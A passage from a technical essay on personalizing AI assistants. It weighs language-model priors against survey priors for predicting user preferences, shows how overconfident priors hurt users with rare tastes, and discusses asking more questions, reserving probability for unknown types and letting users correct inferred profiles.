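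A language model's general knowledge might fill some of these gaps. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested this on real choices from seven surveys, with 100 test users from each. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, descriptions of the choice and the person, and had it estimate trade-offs such as how many Swiss francs a commuter would pay to save an hour. They built a prior around these estimates and updated it with the person's choices. Before any updates, the prior's accuracy in predicting choices was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than that of a prior with no information.

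Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the language model's prior was about as good as one fitted to between six and 40 earlier users. In every dataset, the average preferences from a survey of 25 or more earlier users were at least as useful as the language model's estimates. But a survey of 25 people has only a 22 per cent chance of including a type of user that makes up 1 per cent of the population, so surveys improve the prior for typical users before they improve it for rare ones.

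Buyers in the United States and China answered the same questions about cars in two of the surveys, so the two groups can be compared. Lower log-loss is better, and assigning equal probability to each of three cars gives a log-loss of 1.099.

| Source of the prior | US buyers | Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| Language model, told only about the choice | 0.962 | 1.077 |
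| Language model, also told about the buyer | 0.989 | 1.150 |
| Survey of other buyers in the same country | 0.797 | 0.985 |

Details such as age, income and city made the predictions worse in both countries, and for Chinese buyers they made the prior worse than having no information. That prior still predicted about 44 per cent of Chinese buyers' choices correctly, compared with 36 per cent without information, so its main problem was overconfidence. Part of the gap between the countries probably exists because Chinese buyers' choices were less predictable, since the survey-based prior also helped less in China. The results show that a language model's prior can fit one population much better than another on the same task. But Chinese car buyers are a large group, and these averages don't show how well the prior fits people with unusual tastes within either country.

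An overconfident prior hurts unusual users most. Arcanjo and colleagues used the model to generate a plausible range for each trade-off among Swiss travellers, but had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before learning with the prior was reasonably fast. Suppose a trade-off follows a bell curve and the assumed spread is 16 times too small. Someone one true standard deviation from the average should be 1.6 times less likely than an average person, but under the prior they are 2^185 times less likely. By the log2(1/p) rule, the assistant would need the equivalent of 185 extra questions to offset this difference. Arcanjo and colleagues instead used one wide spread for every trade-off. Choudhury and colleagues gave their descriptions equal probability for a similar reason, after finding that the model's guesses in Twenty Questions clustered on a few famous names.

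Tests with simulated users cannot establish how well these priors fit real minorities. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers about articles and email addresses but not about the ethics of stealing bread. If the same kind of model supplies both the prior and the simulated users, they may share errors that the test then fails to detect.

### Asking more, reserving probability and accepting corrections

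**Asking more after a surprise.** In the example with 23 types, the assistant can reserve sessions of more than four questions for users who have said "no" to A, B and C. This raises the average from 2.0 questions to 2.7 and removes every error, provided people with rare types are willing to continue. If half of them give up after four questions and get a guess, the average error is 9 per cent. Mistaken answers also make some sessions unnecessarily long. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, about 4 per cent of all users are type A but enter a long session.

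The assistant has to track its uncertainty to know when to continue. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing factorisation methods for reducing each user to a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. Shenfeld and colleagues do calculate uncertainty to choose the next pair, and an assistant could use the same figure to decide when to stop.

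Choudhury and colleagues' method discards any description that gave the user's answer a probability below 20 per cent, and writes new ones. This helps when none of the first descriptions fit the user. But the method checks new descriptions against all earlier answers, so one mistaken answer can exclude the right description for the rest of the session. Someone who errs on 10 per cent of questions has a 41 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in five questions.

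Mixing the prior with a flat one helps when a new user belongs to a known type to which the prior gives too little probability, but not when the user's type is missing from the list. To cover that case, the assistant can reserve, say, 5 per cent for "none of these", which adds only about 0.07 of a question for known types. Suppose known types give their expected answer 90 per cent of the time, and the assistant treats an unknown type's answers as coin tosses. Two answers that no known type is expected to give then raise the probability of an unknown type from 5 to 57 per cent, and a third raises it to 87 per cent.

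But such answers come only from questions on which all known types agree. With 5 per cent set aside, such a question has an expected information gain of 0.03 bits, compared with 0.53 for one that separates two equally likely known types. An assistant that maximises information gain will therefore almost never ask it. A developer who wants to detect unknown types has to schedule the question, which adds one question for every user. A positive result shows only that the prior has failed, so the assistant still has to find out what the person wants, perhaps with an open question.

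Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response relies on inferred preferences and letting them change those preferences. In the example, the assistant could add "is this right?" whenever it has to guess. Only the 20 per cent of users with rare types would see this question, so the average number of questions would rise by 0.2, and the question would reveal every wrong guess. However, these users would already have answered the most questions, and they would also have to correct the wrong guesses.

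Users may not be able to describe the correction accurately. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on PRISM, a language model judged responses based on participants' own written instructions to be better than the standard response 62 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent for responses based on five comparisons. Showing the user a few example responses alongside the inferred profile may therefore work better than asking for a written correction.

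A displayed profile is also a default, so it is a frame in the sense used earlier. Li and colleagues warn that people may give a model's predictions too much weight. If a user accepts a wrong profile because it looks authoritative, the records will list that user as a confirmed member of the majority type. If developers then fit the next prior to those records, it will give the user's real type even less probability.
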